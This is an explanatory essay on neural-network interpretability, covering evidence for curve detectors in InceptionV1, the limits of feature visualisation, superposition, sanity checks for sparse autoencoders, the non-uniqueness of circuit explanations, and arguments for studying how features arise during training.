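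In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested in several ways whether certain units detect curves, concentrating on one unit. They began with feature visualisation, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they adjusted the procedure to favour varied images. This makes it unlikely that the unit responds equally strongly to some other pattern, but it does not show what causes weaker responses.

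Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the curve detector. The strongest activations came reliably from curves. Weak activations were far more common, and many of those images had no curve that Cammarata could see. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the detector's average output. The researchers attributed much of the remainder to labelling errors, because tracing the activations back one layer revealed faint curves in many of the images not labelled as curves. That check is slightly circular, since it redraws each image using the earlier line and curve units that feed the detector.

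A plain arc drawn on an empty background could raise the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, so the unit is not a clock detector, even though many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks. Changing the arc's colour made little difference, but turning it away from the preferred orientation stopped the unit from activating. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes to an arc could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

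Rotating photographs showed that the ten units form a family. As one unit's response faded, the response of the next one rose.

These tests treat the unit as a black box, but its weights are available too. The layer before 3b has simpler curve detectors, and each connects to a unit in 3b through a 5 by 5 grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that when the two units prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid themselves form a curve. The later unit therefore looks for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at those points. A second, unrelated cause of firing would have to act through the many small weights whose role the researchers don't understand. (The grids combine two steps of the computation and leave out the ReLU between them, so they are a close summary and not the exact mechanism.)

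Finally, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built replacements for the learned curve detectors by setting about 50,000 weights according to their account of the algorithm, without training. The artificial units responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did, across a range of radii and orientations, though they worked less well with varied colours and textures. The account is hard to dismiss as just an interpretation of pictures, because it was detailed enough to build units that behave similarly.

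This is the best evidence so far that a convolutional network composes later features from earlier ones. Units in the next layer in turn combine the curve detectors' outputs to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. But the seven arguments in *Zoom In* don't include a measurement of how much worse InceptionV1 would classify photographs without its curve detectors, or address why training produced them.

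### When visualisations mislead

Feature visualisation is the least reliable of these tests. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which it gives completely wrong answers. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualisation, and connected the three as follows:

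B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large constant, say 100. For a photograph with D = 3 and F = 7, B is 0 and C is 7, so A behaves exactly like the feather unit. For a synthetic image with the same values, B is 3 and C is 0, so A behaves like the doughnut unit. Visualising A therefore produces a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. The researchers did this to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation, with no loss of accuracy.

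Gradient descent is unlikely to build such a circuit on its own, so the test on an unmodified InceptionV1 matters more. For each class, Geirhos and colleagues visualised the corresponding output unit, fed the resulting image back into the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those for photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph were.

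They also proved that even a perfect visualisation guarantees very little. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know exactly which images produce the extremes, we could guess 0.5 for every other image and never be wrong by more than 0.5. No method of using those two images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. This is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how often visualisations of trained units mislead.

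The case for curve detectors holds despite these objections because photographs, drawings and weights support it independently. The comparison of activations also concerned output units, which are much further from the pixels than layer 3b. The objections do weaken the many claims about deeper units that rest on a visualisation and a few top-scoring images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

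### Units with several meanings

Many units don't have a single meaning. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic and note that they make weights much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

A network could benefit from using combinations of units to represent features, because it could then store more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has four units, and each feature switches on two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can store six features. A later unit can recover the feature stored in units 1 and 2 by adding their activations, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU, which gives 1 for that feature and 0 for any of the others. But each unit now responds to three unrelated features.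 The scheme also fails when features occur together, because the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 switch on the same units as the pairs 1–3 and 2–4. It therefore suits features that rarely appear in the same place.

In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars by their windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs, an arrangement called superposition. They suggest that this saves units for more important tasks, though the weights alone can't confirm that this is why it happens.

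Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. They approximate a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

where b is a constant, each d_i is a direction, and only a few of the coefficients f_i(x) are nonzero for any input. This is the idea behind Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, applied to activations instead of pixels.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used the method to revisit the curve detectors. The ten known units had left two large gaps in the range of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues had partly explained these gaps by pointing to other units that respond to curves in two very different directions. The autoencoder found curve features that matched the known units and others that filled several gaps. It split one of the double-curve units mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. With a stronger penalty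 on activity, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve features grew.

Studying individual units had therefore given an incomplete picture of the family, and a feature can exist without a unit of its own. But the result for the double-curve unit depends on a penalty the researcher chooses, so it's hard to say which decomposition the network actually uses. Gorton calls the study a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic count.

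### Readable features in random networks

A method that finds readable features should find fewer of them in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of trained models and of copies with random weights. Another language model then described each feature from text that activated it, and tried to predict from the description where the feature would be active.

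In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They were nearly useless only in a control that gave each word fragment new random numbers every time it appeared. The likely reason is that text is already structured, and a random network that receives consistent inputs can preserve much of that structure, just as random 3 by 3 filters preserve most of the information in an image patch.

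The features still differed in a way that the scores did not capture. In trained models, deeper features responded to a wider variety of word fragments, as we would expect of more abstract features. In random models, features at every depth mostly responded to only one or a few fragments. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies with different results. Description scores did distinguish trained from random networks when the networks had a single layer, and autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

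Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. One of their baselines fixed the directions d_i at random values, and another let each direction move only about 37 degrees from its random start. The baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders on standard tests:

| Test | Partly random baselines | Fully trained autoencoders |
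|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The researchers suggest that autoencoders may themselves train in something like the lazy regime, fitting the data without moving far from their starting directions. However, a direction allowed to move up to 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target that was originally unrelated to it, so that baseline is only partly random.

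Their test on artificial data avoids this problem because the correct features are known. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best one recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The autoencoders recovered the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

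Gorton's report doesn't include an untrained InceptionV1 for comparison. This objection is weaker for the new curve features than for the others, because they also responded to drawn curves at specific orientations. Still, running the same drawings through a randomly initialized copy of the network would be an easy and useful control.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose that every unit has a clear meaning. There may still be more than one correct account of how the units work together. Take a network that computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and its output is 3h₁ − 4h₂:

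| Inputs that are on | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

We could say that h₁ detects "at least one input", h₂ detects "both inputs", and the output is the first but not the second. With different thresholds, we could also swap the roles of h₁ and h₂, and both accounts fit every row.

An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose we turn one input on but set h₁ to 0, its value when neither input is on. The output becomes −2, which we can count as a 0. The first account predicts this change. Under the second account, h₁ already meant "not both", so the output should not have changed.

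Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how far such interventions narrow the choice of explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR and enumerated the possible explanations. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on its own, and each circuit could be interpreted in 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from candidate algorithms and required each to predict the result of every intervention. Two algorithms passed this test, and there were 159 ways in total of locating them in the network.

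Increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a circuit that implements a completely different algorithm.

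Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation only has to be useful for predicting and controlling the network, so two different explanations of the same network can both be good. This standard seems reasonable for engineering, but it isn't enough for explaining how features form, because two incompatible algorithms would need different training histories.

Another reply is that the circuits may differ only superficially. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the rest. In all but the smallest model, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained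 small models to follow two rules that used different components, and their tests detected the difference.

By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven kinds of analysis choice and reported that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. So different circuits sometimes describe the same mechanism, but this has to be tested in each case.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of selected groups of 12 units in three language models. The models answered riddles that involve an intermediate step. In one riddle, the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar, the Lion King villain. Copying activations from a question about Simba into all 12 units usually changed the answer to "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where this kind of intervention reversed the model's preference, two sets with no units in common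 could each reverse it alone.

The curve circuit is less vulnerable to this problem than a circuit chosen because it is sufficient. Its explanation covers all the large weights entering a unit, which leaves less room for a rival explanation. This is close to the suggestion by Méloux and colleagues that an explanation should account for the parts it leaves out.

### Prominent features and hidden differences

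A feature can explain little of a layer's activity and still affect the output as much as a feature that explains nearly all of it. Suppose a and b are independent features that are each 1 or −1, and a layer stores them as h₁ = 10a and h₂ = b. The next layer computes 0.1h₁ + h₂, which equals a + b, so the output depends equally on both features. But a accounts for 99% of the variance in the layer that stores them, so b would look like noise in a principal component analysis.

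In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report several features of an input, each with the same role in the output. Even when a network had learned all the features equally well, those that were simpler or learned earlier took up more of its representation. The order of learning can therefore still affect the activations long after the network has learned the harder features.

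Methods for comparing or decomposing representations tend to favor features that explain more of the variance. For example, a sparse autoencoder that must reconstruct activations from few features will tend to capture the prominent ones first. If edges are prominent because they are easy to learn and learned early, such an analysis could overstate how much the network relies on them.

Networks with the same output can have different internal features. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each draw a single picture by computing a colour for every position. Some had evolved over many generations on a website where people chose the pictures they liked, and others had been trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. The evolved networks were more orderly inside. The trained networks had what the researchers call fractured entangled representations,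 in which pieces of one regularity in the picture are scattered through the network and mixed with pieces of others.

Training a network to draw only one picture does little to encourage good internal organisation, so we shouldn't assume that image classifiers are equally disorderly. The curve detectors, which are ten rotated copies of one mechanism, are quite orderly. Ziyin and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, separately trained linear networks have matching representations. But Kumar's comparison shows that we can't infer a network's internal organisation from its output alone, and that the route to a solution can matter.

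### From "present and used" to "needed"

This evidence can fall short, at several points, of supporting the natural inference that training produced a feature because the task needs it.

Even showing that a network uses a feature is difficult. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected units to zero while a small language model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. This drop does not show that the units store something about the cities, because their activations were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with values from a different question changed almost nothing. Zeroing the units disrupted the later layers, which depended on this roughly constant signal. Replacing a unit's activation with one from another input is therefore a better test of what the unit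 contributes than setting it to zero.

A network can also depend on a feature that the task doesn't require. Because of the co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues measured, damaging an early feature in a trained network can hurt performance even if a network trained without that feature would do equally well. First-layer filters are the clearest case, because similar energy profiles form with random labels and deep VGG networks do about as well when the first layer stays random.

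A feature can also be a side effect. Curve detectors in many networks respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that this might help detect wheels, clock faces or fur, or that it might have no use of its own and result from a convenient way of wiring a curve detector. Evolutionary biologists call such by-products spandrels. Finding the comb pattern in many networks wouldn't decide between these explanations, because every network with the same wiring would have the same side effect.

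For this reason, universality, the appearance of the same features in different networks, is weaker evidence than it seems that those features are necessary. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. It suggests that curve detectors don't depend on ImageNet's classes. But all of these networks were trained to classify photographs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the photographs from the effect of the labels.

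Different claims about the curve detectors need different experiments:

| Claim | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Images are enough | Train on the same photographs with random labels | Curve detectors still form |
| Labels matter | Keep the photographs, but use labels that depend only on colour | Fewer or weaker curve detectors form |
| The images must contain curves | Keep the labels, but remove curved boundaries from the images | Curve detectors disappear |
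| The task needs them | Prevent them from forming throughout training | Accuracy stays lower, even with longer training |

Each experiment needs a control. Removing curves from photographs also removes other information, so we should compare its effect with that of an equally large change that leaves the curves intact. A network that can't form curve detectors in single units might store the same information in combinations of units, as Yunis suspected after barring networks from using certain directions, so we should measure how the whole layer responds to the drawn curves.

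If accuracy did stay lower, that would show that the feature helps this architecture with this amount of data. It wouldn't show that training produced the feature because of its final benefit, since each step of gradient descent is based only on the current loss. A curve detector might form because it corrects an error at step 1,000 and then survive because later layers have come to depend on it, even if a better feature now corrects that error.

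Testing what causes curve detectors to form requires intervening during training. We could save the network just before they form, then continue training one copy normally and another with the images that seem to drive their growth removed from the loss. If the detectors fail to form only in the second copy, and removing an equal number of other images has no effect, that would be good evidence that the removed images cause them to form. Each step of gradient descent is a sum over examples, so we can also calculate how much each class of images added to a particular weight.

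### The case for studying training itself

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that this kind of work should be central to the science of AI. They think AI researchers who study and repair finished models without asking how the behaviour arose are like film-makers who leave mistakes to be fixed after shooting. In their view, interpretability mostly describes what a model computes, and usually examines one model at one moment in its training.

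One proposal is to measure progress by three increasingly demanding abilities: predicting a property before training finishes, changing the course of training when it goes wrong, and designing training to produce a chosen property. One example is a study that varied the complexity of the sentences used to train language models. The data determined whether the models learned hierarchical grammatical rules or surface shortcuts. Varying the data in this way gives much stronger evidence about the origin of a feature than finding the rule in one finished model.

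Their argument has limits, some of which Biderman and colleagues acknowledge. A curve fitted to past training runs can predict the next one without explaining anything. Some questions don't depend on a model's history. We can find out whether a classifier fails on colour negatives by showing it some. Retraining the largest models under many conditions would also be extremely expensive. Finally, a study of when curve detectors form has to begin with a reliable way to recognise one, which came from taking a finished network apart.

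Simon and colleagues propose a related kind of theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics would predict averages and other coarse quantities from the architecture, data, task and learning rule, just as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. As evidence that such a theory is emerging, they cite solvable models, simplifying limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of settings such as the learning rate, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks.

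Critics reply that this work has mostly explained phenomena that were already known. Its clearest practical success is a set of rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones, and researchers could have worked out much of that with simple models or trial and error. Critics also note that the theory isn't meant to identify the algorithm in a particular network. Simon and colleagues partly accept this, saying that learning mechanics should leave out detail and make clear where it fails.

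The work on first-layer filters supports both sides. Chowers and Weiss's formula for the energy profile is the kind of coarse, testable prediction that Simon and colleagues want, but it can't be used to tell edge filters from spot filters. The neural feature ansatz, one of the empirical laws that Simon and colleagues list, also has known exceptions, including one that Boix-Adsera, a co-author of their proposal, helped construct.

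Another criticism is that the field lacks a theory of data. Networks generalise because their training data share some structure with new data, and nobody can yet describe that structure well. A theory of data can't be the whole answer, because different architectures and optimisers learn different things from the same data. But the gap matters for curve detectors, because most of the solvable models take Gaussian noise or random strings of 1 and −1 as input, which contain no curves.
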